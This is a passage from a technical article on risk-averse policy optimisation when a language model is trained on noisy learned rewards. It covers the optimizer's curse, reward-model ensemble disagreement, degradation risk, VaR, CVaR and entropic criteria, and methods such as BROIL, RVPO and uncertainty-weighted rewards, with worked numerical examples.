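# Risk-averse policy optimisation under uncertain rewards: definitions, proofs and assumptions

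## How can optimising an uncertain reward make a policy worse?

Risk-averse policy optimisation is a group of methods for training a decision rule when the designer has only a noisy estimate of the reward. An ordinary optimiser treats the estimate as the true reward. A risk-averse optimiser also accounts for how large the estimate's errors are likely to be, and changes the decision rule less where they are large. The ideas come from decision analysis, finance and reinforcement learning. Much of the recent work concerns language models, because developers train them on scores from another model, which learned from a limited number of human judgements.

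A central result in this area compares how likely a cautious policy and an ordinary one are to end up worse than the policy they started from. It appears in three texts with different assumptions and evidence. The first is the preprint *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, November 2024). *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, July 2025) extended the result. The third text is a revision of the 2024 preprint, retitled *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, in a copy stored in October 2026.

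### From human preferences to a policy

A language model takes a prompt, x, and returns a response, y. It is an example of a policy, π, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Optimisation starts from a reference policy, π₀, usually a model that already writes competent text. The designer wants the policy to earn a high true reward, r*(x, y), but nobody can write that function down.

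Developers therefore estimate it from comparisons. They collect two responses to each of many prompts and ask people which response they prefer. They then train a neural network, the reward model, to give each response a score R(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, connects scores to choices:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)]))

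Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible under this formula. The formula is an assumption. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, a July talk about the project, Gopalan (2024) doubted that people carry such a preference model in their heads.

Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Adding 100 points to the score of every response to a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so preference data can determine the reward only up to a constant, which may differ from prompt to prompt. This constant doesn't affect which policy is best. Each policy's probabilities over the responses to a prompt sum to one, so the extra 100 points raise every policy's expected reward equally. But the constant matters when measuring uncertainty,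 because one reward model can score every response to a prompt five points higher than another model does, and that difference has no bearing on the choice of policy.

With the reward model in hand, the developers look for the policy that solves

maximise the average of R(x, y) over prompts x and responses y drawn from π, subject to KL(π‖π₀) ≤ ε.

The KL divergence is the average of ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over the responses that π produces. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows when π often produces responses that π₀ would rarely give. The policies close enough to the reference policy to satisfy the limit form a trust region with radius ε. In practice, developers mostly use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), usually with a KL penalty subtracted from the reward, which discourages divergence from π₀ without strictly limiting it.

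The exact solution π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β), where β is a positive number that shrinks as the radius grows. Errors in the score therefore affect a response's weight exponentially. At β = 1, a response whose score is two points too high receives about 7.4 times the weight, relative to other responses, that the correct score would have given it. The KL limit restricts how far the policy moves in total, but it doesn't account for how reliable each score is, so the policy can shift towards overrated responses and get worse.

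### Uncertainty about the reward and randomness in the outcome

Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of what the reward is, and more evidence reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that remains when the reward is fully known. Suppose a policy gives one of two answers with equal probability, and one is known to be worth 0 and the other 10. The outcome varies, but all the uncertainty is aleatoric because the reward of each answer is known. Suppose a second policy always gives the same answer, which is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10 given what we know. Its outcome never varies, and all the uncertainty is epistemic. Both policies have an expected reward of 5, but a person could reasonably be wary of either one without minding the other.

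The comparison in the three texts concerns ignorance of the reward. Banerjee and his co-authors care about the policy's expected true reward, which already averages over the responses the policy samples. The randomness comes from the reward model, because slightly different training would have produced different scores and therefore a different optimised policy. The revision by Banerjee and Gopalan therefore describes the reward covariance, the matrix of variances and covariances of the errors in the scores, as epistemic.

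In the July 2025 paper, Banerjee and colleagues name three causes of errors in reward models. The models learn from far less data than language models do, typically hundreds of thousands of preference pairs. Their training is random, because it processes the data in small batches and stops after very few passes. When developers ask people or other AI systems for absolute scores instead of comparisons, the scores vary because opinions differ.

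Diversity of opinion is a poor fit for the label "epistemic". A larger survey would give a more precise estimate of the average opinion, but opinions would remain just as spread out around it. A variance that reflects this spread measures how much people differ, rather than uncertainty about their average opinion. The July 2025 paper uses both kinds of variance in the same formula, so readers have to check what "uncertainty" means in each experiment.

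### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Noise can do harm even if it is as likely to push a score up as down. An optimiser picks the options with high scores, and a score can be high because the option is good or because the error was favourable. So even if every estimate is right on average, the estimate of the chosen option is too high on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper for decision analysts, who rank projects by estimated value and recommend the top one.

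The proof takes three lines in Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Write vᵢ for the true value of option i and Vᵢ for its estimate. Let a be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

Vₐ − vₐ ≥ Vₐ − v_b ≥ V_b − v_b.

The left inequality holds because no option is truly better than b, and the right one because no estimate exceeds that of a. The noise does not affect which option is b, so the last expression is zero on average, and the average disappointment, Vₐ − vₐ, cannot be negative. The same argument applies when the options are all the policies inside a trust region rather than single projects, so the optimised policy's estimated reward overstates its true reward on average.

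The size of the effect depends on the number of options. In Smith and Winkler's example, which Ben-Haim reproduces, all options have the same true value and the estimates have independent normal errors of equal size. The expected disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations of the error with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. It keeps growing, but more slowly, and the same calculation gives about 4.9 for a million options. A language model has vastly more possible responses than that, although their errors are hardly independent. Positive dependence reduces the effect, and if every option has the same error, the ranking is unaffected and the curse disappears.

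Differences in true value also reduce expected disappointment, though less than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler considered three options with true values −Δ, 0 and +Δ and errors of standard deviation one. In their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), they traced the original figures to a mistake in their simulation and raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for Δ = 1 and from 0.05 to 0.21 for Δ = 2.

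An option can fall short of its estimate and still be a good choice. In the Δ = 1 case, the truly best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time, while a direct calculation shows that the truly worst option does so in only about 5% of draws. Picking the highest estimate gives an average true reward of roughly 0.7, compared with 0 for picking at random. When the noise is the same size on every option, optimisation usually helps.

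Unequal noise can make an optimiser choose a worse option more often. Suppose two options have the same true value, but the error in one estimate has standard deviation 3 and the error in the other has standard deviation 1. Each has the higher estimate half the time. When the noisy option is chosen, its estimate is too high by 2.3 on average, compared with 0.25 for the steady one. This nine-to-one ratio is the ratio of the variances. With more options, the noisy one is also chosen too often. If one of ten equally good options has the larger error, it ranks first in about 31% of draws instead of 10%. If the noisy option's true value is one point below that of a single steady rival, the optimiser still picks it 38% of the time, compared with 24% if both errors had standard deviation 1. A reward model trained on patchy data has this kind of unequal noise, with reliable scores for familiar kinds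 of response and erratic scores for unfamiliar ones.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The analyst combines each estimate with a prior belief about the option's value, giving the prior most weight where the estimate is noisiest, and then ranks the options by the result. This removes the curse under the assumed probabilities, but Ben-Haim asks where those probabilities come from. Nobody has a good prior over the true rewards of a language model's responses. Developers can, however, train several reward models and see how much they differ.

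### How far ten reward heads disagree

Banerjee and Gopalan made such a measurement with ten reward models. They took Gemma-2B-it, a small open language model from Google, added an output layer that turns the model's internal state into a score, and trained the whole model on about 50,000 preference pairs. They then added nine more output layers, or heads, froze everything beneath them, and trained only the ten heads for half a pass over the data. Each head is a linear map from 2,048 numbers to one score. In his talk, Gopalan described the ten models as trained completely independently, but both the 2024 preprint and the revision show that they share one frozen base.

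Banerjee and Gopalan used prompts from RewardBench, a public collection in which each prompt has one accepted and one rejected response. They computed the variance of the ten scores for each accepted response. In the revision, the median variance is between 3.81 and 5.14, depending on the dataset, so scores from heads with the same configuration and training data typically have a standard deviation of about two points.

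This measure exaggerates the problem because it counts disagreement about the constant. Suppose one head scores both responses to a prompt three points higher than another head does. The raw variance rises, but the two heads predict the same preference and push a policy in the same direction. The opening illustration in both the 2024 preprint and the July 2025 paper has the same weakness. It shows ten models giving widely varying scores to one answer about who created Superman, but scores for a single answer don't show whether the models would rank any two answers differently.

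Subtracting the rejected score from the accepted score removes the constant. The variance of this difference across the ten heads is much smaller, with a mean of 2.37 on the Chat dataset and 0.09 on the Reasoning dataset. On Chat, the heads' estimates of how much better the accepted response is differ by about 1.5 points, easily enough to reverse a close comparison. On Reasoning, they differ by about 0.3 points. The 2024 preprint correctly concludes from these differences that the heads are not just translations of one another, although on Reasoning they nearly are.

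A rough calculation shows that the heads' errors on the two responses are strongly correlated. If each response's score had a variance of 4 and the errors were independent, the difference between the scores would have a variance of 8. A variance of 2.37 implies a correlation of about 0.7, and 0.09 implies about 0.99. By Smith and Winkler's reasoning, this correlation is helpful because shared errors do not mislead a choice between responses. But it conflicts with the mathematics in the 2024 preprint and the July 2025 paper, which assumes that errors on different responses are independent. The revision drops that assumption.

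The ensemble's spread can understate or overstate the true error. All ten heads use the same frozen base, so a mistake in the base affects all of them, and they can give similar wrong scores. The heads were also trained for only half a pass over the data, so some of the spread may come from their random starting weights. Training ten full models from scratch might produce a larger or smaller spread.

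### A three-armed bandit

A bandit example from Banerjee and Gopalan's 2024 preprint shows how such errors can make a policy worse. A bandit is a choice among several "arms", each with its own reward; here the arms stand for the possible responses to one prompt. Arm 1 has the lowest true reward and arm 3 the highest. The estimate for arm 1 is very noisy, while the estimates for arms 2 and 3 are reliable. In an unlucky draw, arm 1 appears to be the best, and a policy optimised on the estimates shifts probability towards it.

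Banerjee and colleagues measured this in the July 2025 paper. The reference policy plays each arm with equal probability and earns 1.4833 on average. They drew 1,000 sets of estimates and optimised two policies on each set, one without using the variances (the vanilla policy) and one using them (the variance-aware policy). The vanilla policy had a 39% chance of earning less than the reference, compared with 0.15% for the variance-aware policy. Since 0.15% of 1,000 draws is 1.5 draws, the smaller figure presumably comes from a fitted curve rather than a count. The revision repeats both figures, but its text does not give the arms' true rewards or variances.

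In an invented example with similar results, three arms have true rewards of 1, 1.5 and 2. The reward estimates have a standard deviation of 3.5 for arm 1 and 0.12 for the other two. For a small step away from equal probabilities, the vanilla policy changes each arm's probability in proportion to its estimate minus the average of the three estimates. The resulting change in expected true reward is the sum of these probability changes, each multiplied by the arm's true reward. This sum is proportional to R₃ − R₁, where R₁ and R₃ are the estimates for arms 1 and 3. Arm 2's estimate has no effect because its true reward equals the average true reward. The expected true reward therefore falls whenever the estimate for arm 1 exceeds the estimate for arm 3, which happens in 39% of draws.

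If the optimiser scales down each arm's change by the variance of its estimate, the probability of arm 1 hardly moves, however high or low its estimate. Whether the policy improves then depends almost entirely on whether the estimates rank arms 2 and 3 correctly, and they rank them wrongly in about 0.16% of draws.

A contrast this large requires extreme inputs. In the invented example, the variance of arm 1 is about 850 times that of the other arms. If all three variances were equal, the two policies would move in the same direction and fail equally often. The example also gives the optimiser the exact variances, whereas a developer has to estimate them, for instance from ten heads on a shared base.

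## What does it mean for a policy to be averse to reward uncertainty?

Risk requires something random, and researchers differ on what that is. Let V(π, r) be the average reward that a policy π earns under the reward function r. The gain of an optimised policy π over the reference policy π₀ is G = V(π, r*) − V(π₀, r*), where r* is the true reward function. Once the policy and the true reward are fixed, G is a single number, so it is risky only if we treat either the policy or the true reward as random.

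### The estimate as random, or the reward as random

In the sampling view, the true reward is fixed, while the estimate R varies from one training of the reward model to the next, and the optimised policy π(R) varies with it. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, the retitled revision of the 2024 preprint, take this view. They treat R as a normal draw with mean r* and covariance Σ, and define the risk of an optimisation procedure as

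P[ V(π(R), r*) ≤ V(π₀, r*) ],

where the probability covers the draws of R. This is the degradation risk. The theorem in the July 2025 paper by Banerjee and colleagues compares the same probability for its two policies.

In the Bayesian view, the data are fixed and the true reward varies. Developers have one dataset, D, and many reward functions could have produced it. They start from a prior distribution over reward functions, update it on the data, and obtain a posterior distribution that gives each candidate a probability. For any one policy π, the degradation risk is then

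P[ V(π, r*) ≤ V(π₀, r*) | D ],

and the probability covers the candidates for r*.

Sampling risk and Bayesian risk can differ widely. Suppose a prompt has two responses, one truly worth a point more than the other, and the estimated difference has a normal error with standard deviation 1. An optimiser that shifts probability towards the response with the higher estimate makes the policy worse in 16% of draws of the data, which is its sampling risk. If a particular dataset gives an estimated difference of 0.2 points, the Bayesian risk of the same shift is 42% under a flat prior, which favours no value in advance. If the estimated difference is 2 points, the Bayesian risk is 2.3%.

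The 16% is a sampling risk, which describes the procedure across hypothetical datasets and depends on the true difference, which the developers don't know. The 42% is a Bayesian risk. It describes one policy given the data in hand, and developers can compute it only after choosing a prior. The sampling risk averaged over rewards drawn from the prior equals the Bayesian risk averaged over datasets, because both averages are the overall probability of a bad update.

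With normal errors and a flat prior, both views also lead to the same update. The posterior for r* is then normal with mean R and covariance Σ. Let d = π − π₀ be the change in the policy's probabilities. The Bayesian degradation risk is Φ(−Rᵀd / √(dᵀΣd)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For small steps, this risk is lowest when d is proportional to Σ⁻¹R, after a correction that keeps the probabilities summing to one. In their revision, Banerjee and colleagues derive the same direction from the sampling view. A designer can therefore train the same policy under either view, but "5% risk" would mean something different under each.

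### From a distribution to a score

An optimiser needs one number per policy, so the designer has to reduce the distribution of an uncertain return or gain, X, to a score. The mean, E[X], is the risk-neutral choice. The mean-variance criterion subtracts a multiple of the variance,

E[X] − (k/2) · Var[X],

where a larger k means more aversion.

Value at risk, VaR_α[X], is a percentile. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, define it as the largest x for which P(X ≥ x) ≥ α, with α usually between 0.9 and 1. At α = 0.9, X falls below this value at most 10% of the time. Conditional value at risk, CVaR_α[X], is the average of X over the worst 1 − α fraction of cases. Some papers use α for the size of the tail instead, so CVaR at 0.1 in one paper can be the same as CVaR at 0.9 in another.

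The entropic criterion is

−(1/k) · ln E[exp(−kX)].

The score comes from the exponential utility function −exp(−kX), under which each further point lost lowers utility by more than the one before. It is the guaranteed amount that a person with this utility would accept in place of X. For small k it is close to the mean-variance score, and as k grows it approaches the worst possible outcome.

A worst-case criterion scores each policy π by the minimum of V(π, r) over a set U of plausible reward functions r. The designer picks U but assigns no probabilities to the reward functions in it.

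Regret against a baseline redefines X as the difference between the policy's return and a baseline's return under the same reward function. It doesn't change how X is summarised. Brown and colleagues call this difference "baseline regret", although higher values are better. The baseline can be a human demonstrator's behaviour or the reference policy. If it is the reference policy, X is the gain G.

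The choice between gain and absolute return matters for rewards learned from preferences, because preference data leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, and this constant cancels in the gain but not in the absolute return. Suppose the constant is uncertain with standard deviation 5, and a policy's gain over the reference has an independent standard deviation of 1. If both are normal, value at risk at α = 0.9 lowers the policy's score by 1.28 points for the uncertainty of its gain. On absolute returns, the policy scores only 0.13 points below an otherwise identical policy whose gain is certain, because the constant dominates the spread of both. The mean-variance and entropic scores avoid this problem when the constant is independent of the gain, because independent variances add.

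### A case in which the definitions disagree

Gains A and B are invented gains over the reference policy. A is +1 with probability 0.9 and −5 otherwise. B is +1 with probability 0.7 and −0.1 otherwise.

| Criterion | Gain A | Gain B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation risk | 10% | 30% | A |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.67 | B |
| Mean-variance, k = 1 | −1.22 | 0.54 | B |
| Value at risk, α = 0.90 | 1 | −0.1 | A |
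| Value at risk, α = 0.95 | −5 | −0.1 | B |
| CVaR, α = 0.90 | −5 | −0.1 | B |
| Entropic, k = 1 | −2.72 | 0.53 | B |
| Worst case | −5 | −0.1 | B |

Most people would choose B, which has the better average and can lose very little. A has the lower degradation risk because that measure reflects how likely a loss is but ignores its size. If A's loss were 5,000 points instead of 5, its degradation risk would still be 10%. Value at risk also ignores the size of losses beyond its cut-off, and here the policy it favours changes as soon as α rises above 0.90.

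This disagreement comes from the shape of the distribution. If the gains were normal with the same means and variances, the degradation risk would be 41% for A and 9% for B, which reverses the order. A normal approximation can therefore give the wrong ranking by degradation risk when losses are rare and large.

Ties raise another difficulty because the definition in the revision counts "no better than the reference" as a failure, so a policy identical to the reference has a degradation risk of 100%. Banerjee and colleagues intend this, since optimisation takes resources and such an update gains nothing. Degradation risk therefore measures how reliably a policy improves on the reference, and does not distinguish harmless failures from harmful ones.

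### Which scores are coherent?

Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath, in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), proposed four conditions that a financial risk measure should meet. For a score S in which higher is better, they read as follows:

- Monotonicity: if X is at least as high as Y in every case, then S(X) ≥ S(Y).
- Translation invariance: adding a sure amount c raises the score by exactly c.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying X by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number.
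- Superadditivity: S(X + Y) ≥ S(X) + S(Y). For losses, the inequality turns round and the usual name is subadditivity.

The last two together imply that a blend of two policies scores at least the weighted average of their separate scores. A coherent score is therefore concave in X, which makes it much easier to optimise.

CVaR, the worst case over a fixed set and the plain mean all meet the four conditions, but value at risk fails superadditivity. Suppose each of two responses has an independent 4% chance of being 100 points worse than the reference policy, and otherwise matches it. At α = 0.95, a policy that always gives one of them has a value at risk of 0, because the 4% chance of a loss is smaller than the 5% tail. A policy that gives each response half the time has a value at risk of −50, because the chance that at least one is bad is 7.8%. Hedging therefore looks riskier under value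 at risk, but it looks safer under CVaR at the same level, which is −80 for the single response and about −52 for the blend.

The mean-variance score is not monotone. A gain that is 0 or 10 with equal probability is never worse than a sure 0, but at k = 1 it scores 5 − 12.5 = −7.5, while the sure 0 scores 0. The entropic score is monotone and concave but not positively homogeneous, because multiplying the stakes by ten can make a negative score more than ten times as negative. This is arguably desirable for someone who fears large losses. Brown and colleagues point out that their method extends to the entropic score but then requires convex rather than linear optimisation.

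The probability of improving, which is the complement of degradation risk, satisfies only monotonicity. A sure bonus of one point doesn't raise it by one, and multiplying every gain by ten leaves it unchanged. Blending two policies can also lower it. If two policies have independent gains distributed like A, each has a 10% chance of failing to improve, but the policy halfway between them fails whenever either does, which is 19% of the time.

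### What changes when the return is normal

A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, with the policy's probabilities as weights. If the errors in the rewards are jointly normal, the return and the gain are normal too. Let X have mean μ and standard deviation s; for the gain, s² = dᵀΣd. Then

VaR_α[X] = μ − z_α · s,

CVaR_α[X] = μ − [φ(z_α) / (1 − α)] · s,

entropic score = μ − (k/2) · s².

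Here z_α is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability α, and φ is the standard normal density. The VaR formula holds because P(X ≥ x) = Φ((μ − x)/s), which equals α when x = μ − z_α · s. The CVaR formula holds because the average of a standard normal variable below −z_α is −φ(z_α)/(1 − α). The entropic formula follows from E[exp(−kX)] = exp(−kμ + k²s²/2) and is identical to the mean-variance score.

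At α = 0.9 the multiplier of s is 1.28 for value at risk and about 1.75 for CVaR. CVaR at 0.9 therefore ranks normal returns in the same order as value at risk at 0.96, so choosing between the two measures means choosing one number, the multiplier. The two measures also don't differ in coherence for normal returns.

The worst case is also the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation if U is an ellipsoid around the estimate R, made up of all r with (r − R)ᵀΣ⁻¹(r − R) ≤ c². The lowest gain within it is Rᵀd − c · √(dᵀΣd). If a designer chooses c so that the ellipsoid contains the true reward with probability 90%, then c is about 10.9 with 100 uncertain rewards, compared with the 1.28 needed for 90% confidence in the return of one given policy. This helps explain why worst-case methods have a reputation for excessive caution.

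Degradation risk, Φ(−μ/s), depends instead on the ratio of mean to standard deviation. In the July 2025 paper, Banerjee and colleagues compare their variance-aware policy to the Sharpe ratio, a measure from finance that divides an investment's average excess return by its variability. Suppose that a step of length t away from the reference policy has an expected gain of t and a standard deviation of t. The degradation risk is 16% for every t above zero, so it doesn't determine how far to go. Value at risk at α = 0.9 is −0.28t, so a designer who maximises it stays at the reference. The entropic score at k = 1 is t − t²/2, which is highest at t = 1. A risk-neutral designer goes as far as the trust region allows.

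### Optimising a percentile

Delage and Mannor (2010) made the percentile the objective of a planning problem in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*. A Markov decision process is a model of repeated choice in which an agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its parameters usually come from data, and Delage and Mannor consider uncertainty about both the rewards and the moves between states.

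For uncertain rewards, let the vector x record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The policy's return is then rᵀx. Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, restate the problem as

maximise y subject to P(rᵀx ≥ y) ≥ 1 − ε,

where the designer chooses both x and y. With ε = 0.1, the solution is the policy with the highest return that it reaches with 90% probability. The probability covers the possible reward functions, while rᵀx already averages over the luck of individual runs. Delage and Mannor's criterion therefore expresses aversion to ignorance of the reward, as in the Bayesian view.

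For general reward distributions the problem is NP-hard, as the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance in a practical time. If the rewards are normal, the constraint reduces to the formula for value at risk, and the designer maximises

E[r]ᵀx − z₁₋ε · √(xᵀΣx).

When ε is below one half, this is a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that standard software solves efficiently. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) extends the reduction to elliptically symmetric distributions, a family that includes the normal distribution and some with heavier tails.

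Knowing the reward distribution exactly is a strong requirement. Ruan and colleagues relax it by guarding against every distribution within a given distance of a reference distribution. In their model, this problem is equivalent to an ordinary percentile problem with a smaller ε, so uncertainty about the distribution has the same effect as increasing risk aversion.

They also defend value at risk against its critics with a simulation. A decision-maker sees 1,000 reward samples for each of two actions and picks the one that seems to have the better tail. The rewards follow heavy-tailed Student's t-distributions with two to four degrees of freedom, and one action's risk measure is better by 5% to 25%. When the tails are heavier, decision-makers who estimate value at risk choose correctly much more often than those who estimate CVaR. This happens even though the same percentage is a larger absolute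 difference in the CVaR trials, because CVaR lies further out in the tail. CVaR is harder to estimate because it averages over the tail and so depends on a few extreme samples, which have little effect on a percentile like value at risk. Coherence is defined for a risk measure computed on a known distribution, but a developer with ten reward models has only ten samples from that distribution.

### CVaR over a posterior

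Brown and colleagues apply CVaR to imitation learning, in which an agent infers a reward function from demonstrations. Many reward functions usually fit the same demonstrations. Their method, BROIL, takes N samples from the posterior and maximises

λ · E[X] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[X],

where λ = 1 is risk-neutral and λ = 0 considers only the tail. They present it as a middle way between optimising for the average reward function and preparing for the worst one.

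Averaging the outcomes at or below the percentile works only for continuous distributions. Applied to gain A at α = 0.9, it would include every outcome and give 0.40 instead of −5. BROIL therefore uses a general formula,

CVaR_α[X] = max over σ of { σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α) }.

For each sampled reward function, X is linear in the policy's visit frequencies, and one extra variable with linear constraints can express the shortfall max(0, σ − X). The problem therefore becomes a linear program, solvable in polynomial time.

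In one experiment, an agent decides when to replace parts in an ageing machine. The cost of replacement is roughly known. The cost of doing nothing is low on average but has a long tail that grows with age. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 cost functions and set α = 0.99. The risk-neutral policy never replaces anything. The policy for λ = 0 replaces parts with some probability in the second and third of four age states and always in the last. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved the tail while reducing average return only slightly.

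Another experiment shows the effect of the baseline. A demonstrator crosses a grid using only white cells, and the agent must plan from places the demonstrator never visited, where a shortcut runs through red cells with an unknown penalty. At λ = 0 and α = 0.95, the policy that maximises the CVaR of absolute return takes the shortcut through one red cell, because white cells may also carry a penalty and the long way round crosses many of them. The policy that maximises the CVaR of baseline regret avoids red cells altogether. The demonstrator also crossed white cells, so much of their penalty cancels in the regret, and the red cells account for most of the remaining risk.

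*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), which adapts BROIL to policies trained by gradient ascent, states that if the policy and the demonstrator encounter a feature equally often, uncertainty about that feature's reward contributes nothing to the regret. The measure therefore discourages departures from the demonstrator's behaviour in proportion to how uncertain their rewards are, much as a trust region weighted by the reward covariance does. This does not settle whether the measure can support a guarantee against the baseline.

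### Rarely compared behaviour

BROIL requires a posterior, which preference data provide only under further assumptions. *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) starts from a weakness of the Bradley-Terry model, which is that fitting it by maximum likelihood gives each trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) a single reward, whether people compared that trajectory twice or two hundred times.

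Xu and colleagues address this by placing a Beta prior on the probability that a trajectory beats an average one. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this probability into a reward. The prior's two parameters act like counts of wins and losses. Counts of 9 and 1 give a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.09, while counts of 90 and 10 give the same mean but a standard deviation of about 0.03. A neural network learns these parameters, a second model learns a distribution of rewards from them, and CVaR then guides the policy's training. In their illustration, a short route appears better on average, but people have compared its varied trajectories only a few times each, so the risk-averse policy takes a longer, better-documented route.

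The paper's CVaR combines uncertainty about the reward with randomness in the environment and the policy. Its formal definition reweights trajectories, which differ partly because of that randomness, and uncertainty about the reward enters through the learned distribution of rewards. A cautious policy may therefore be avoiding outcomes whose reward is uncertain, or merely outcomes that vary by chance. The printed definition also takes a supremum over the reweightings, which for rewards would average the best cases. Averaging the worst cases requires an infimum. The experiments nevertheless show the behaviour described in the paper's title, with better worst-case results than the baselines in maze and robot-control tasks.

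### Spread across outcomes and across objectives

Much work on "risk-sensitive" policies assumes that the reward function is known. Mannor and Tsitsiklis's *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, for example, studies the mean and variance of the total reward that an agent collects. All of this variance is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance events as the agent acts. Even with a known reward function, finding the policy with the highest mean under a limit on the variance is NP-hard in some cases.

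A recent method for language models measures spread across objectives. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, train models on several scores at once, such as the accuracy, completeness and format of an answer. Averaging these scores lets a high mark on one hide a failure on another. RVPO, short for Reward-Variance Policy Optimization, standardises each score across a group of sampled responses and combines the M standardised scores Z₁, …, Z_M for each response into

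−(1/k) · ln[ (1/M) · Σⱼ exp(−kZⱼ) ].

This is the entropic formula, but it averages over objectives, whereas the Bayesian version averages over possible rewards. When the scores are close together, the result is approximately their mean minus k/2 times their variance. A response with scores of +2 and −2 has the same mean as one with two zeros, but at k = 1 the formula gives it −1.3 instead of 0.

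RVPO works well for its own purpose. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical questions with scoring rubrics, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with RVPO averaged 0.254 at its best checkpoint over five runs, compared with 0.207 for a method that averages the standardised scores. The gap was larger at the end of training, when RVPO scored 0.217 and the averaging method scored 0.042.

The variance in RVPO would remain even if every score were perfectly accurate. For example, an answer known to be correct but in the wrong format has widely spread scores, with no uncertainty about any of them. RVPO can also give extra weight to unreliable rewards. Montero and colleagues corrupted one rubric criterion with symmetric label noise at a rate of 50%, which makes a yes-or-no mark as random as a coin toss. That criterion received about 1.19 times an equal share of the weight under RVPO, and 2.10 times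 under a rule that used only the lowest score. They acknowledge that the method may amplify noise, because it gives more weight to low scores whether the policy is weak or the reward model is wrong. A policy averse to reward uncertainty would give the noisy criterion less weight than the others.

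## How is caution built into the optimisation?

A designer can lower the estimated reward of uncertain responses before the optimiser uses it, or leave the rewards alone and restrict how far the policy may move where they are uncertain. Both approaches modify the usual objective with a KL penalty,

maximise E_π[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where E_π is the average over responses drawn from π. As before, the solution gives each response a weight of π₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β).

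In an invented example, a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, which the reference policy gives equally often. A has an estimated reward of 3 with an error variance of 4, and B has an estimated reward of 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25. The errors are independent and β is 1. The vanilla policy depends only on A's half-point lead and gives A with probability 62%.

### Lowering the reward of each response

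Several simple rules combine the scores of a reward-model ensemble into one cautious score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, trace the common ones to a 2023 paper by Coste and colleagues. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation, or UWO, replaces the reward with

μ(x, y) − λ · σ²(x, y),

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the ensemble's scores and the designer tunes λ. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score that any member gives. Plain averaging uses μ alone and adds no caution.

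At λ = 0.5, UWO lowers A's reward from 3 to 1 and B's from 2.5 to 2.375, and the probability of A falls to 20%. Using the ensemble minimum has a similar effect, but its strength depends on the size of the ensemble. The lowest of several normal scores is, on average, as far below the mean as the highest is above it in Smith and Winkler's example. If these average minimums are used as rewards, the policy chooses A 32% of the time with three models and 14% with ten. Adding models to measure uncertainty better therefore also makes the policy more cautious.

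A lower confidence bound, μ − kσ, subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation instead of the variance. At k = 1, it gives A a probability of 27%. The standard deviation has the same units as the reward, so a developer who doubles every score can keep the same k. Under UWO, doubling the scores quadruples the penalty, so the developer has to halve λ to keep the same balance between the mean and the penalty.

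Suppose each ensemble member also adds its own independent constant to both responses. UWO and the mean-variance score then make the same choice as before, while the lower confidence bound and value at risk become less cautious. Under worst-case optimisation, the member with the lowest constant will often give the minimum score for both responses, so the policy is optimised on that member's scores alone. The ten heads in Banerjee and Gopalan's measurements differed mostly by such constant shifts, so this problem is likely to arise in practice.

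### The entropic reward from two starting points

Hahami and colleagues ask which single number should replace the reward when the designer has a distribution p(r | x, y) over it. They derive one answer from Bayesian inference and another from robust optimisation. The two formulas look alike, but the Bayesian one rewards uncertainty and the robust one penalises it.

The Bayesian derivation treats the choice of a response as an inference problem. It introduces an event O, "this response is optimal", and assumes that

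P(O | x, y, r) = exp(r/β),

after shifting the rewards so that none is above zero. Since r is uncertain, the probability of O for a given response is the average E_p[exp(r/β)]. Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, then gives

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · E_p[exp(r/β)].

This matches the usual solution π₀ · exp(R/β) if the reward is

r_opt = β · ln E_p[exp(r/β)].

High values of r dominate the average of an exponential, so r_opt is never below the mean μ. For a normal distribution, it equals μ + σ²/(2β). A normal distribution has no highest value, so the assumption about O is only informal in this case, as Hahami and colleagues note. In the example, A's reward becomes 5 and B's becomes 2.625, and the policy gives A 91% of the time.

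This bonus comes from the assumption about O rather than from Bayesian reasoning in general. A Bayesian who averages the original objective over the possible rewards gets μ, because a policy's average reward is linear in r. Hahami and colleagues therefore recommend the other derivation for preventing over-optimisation.

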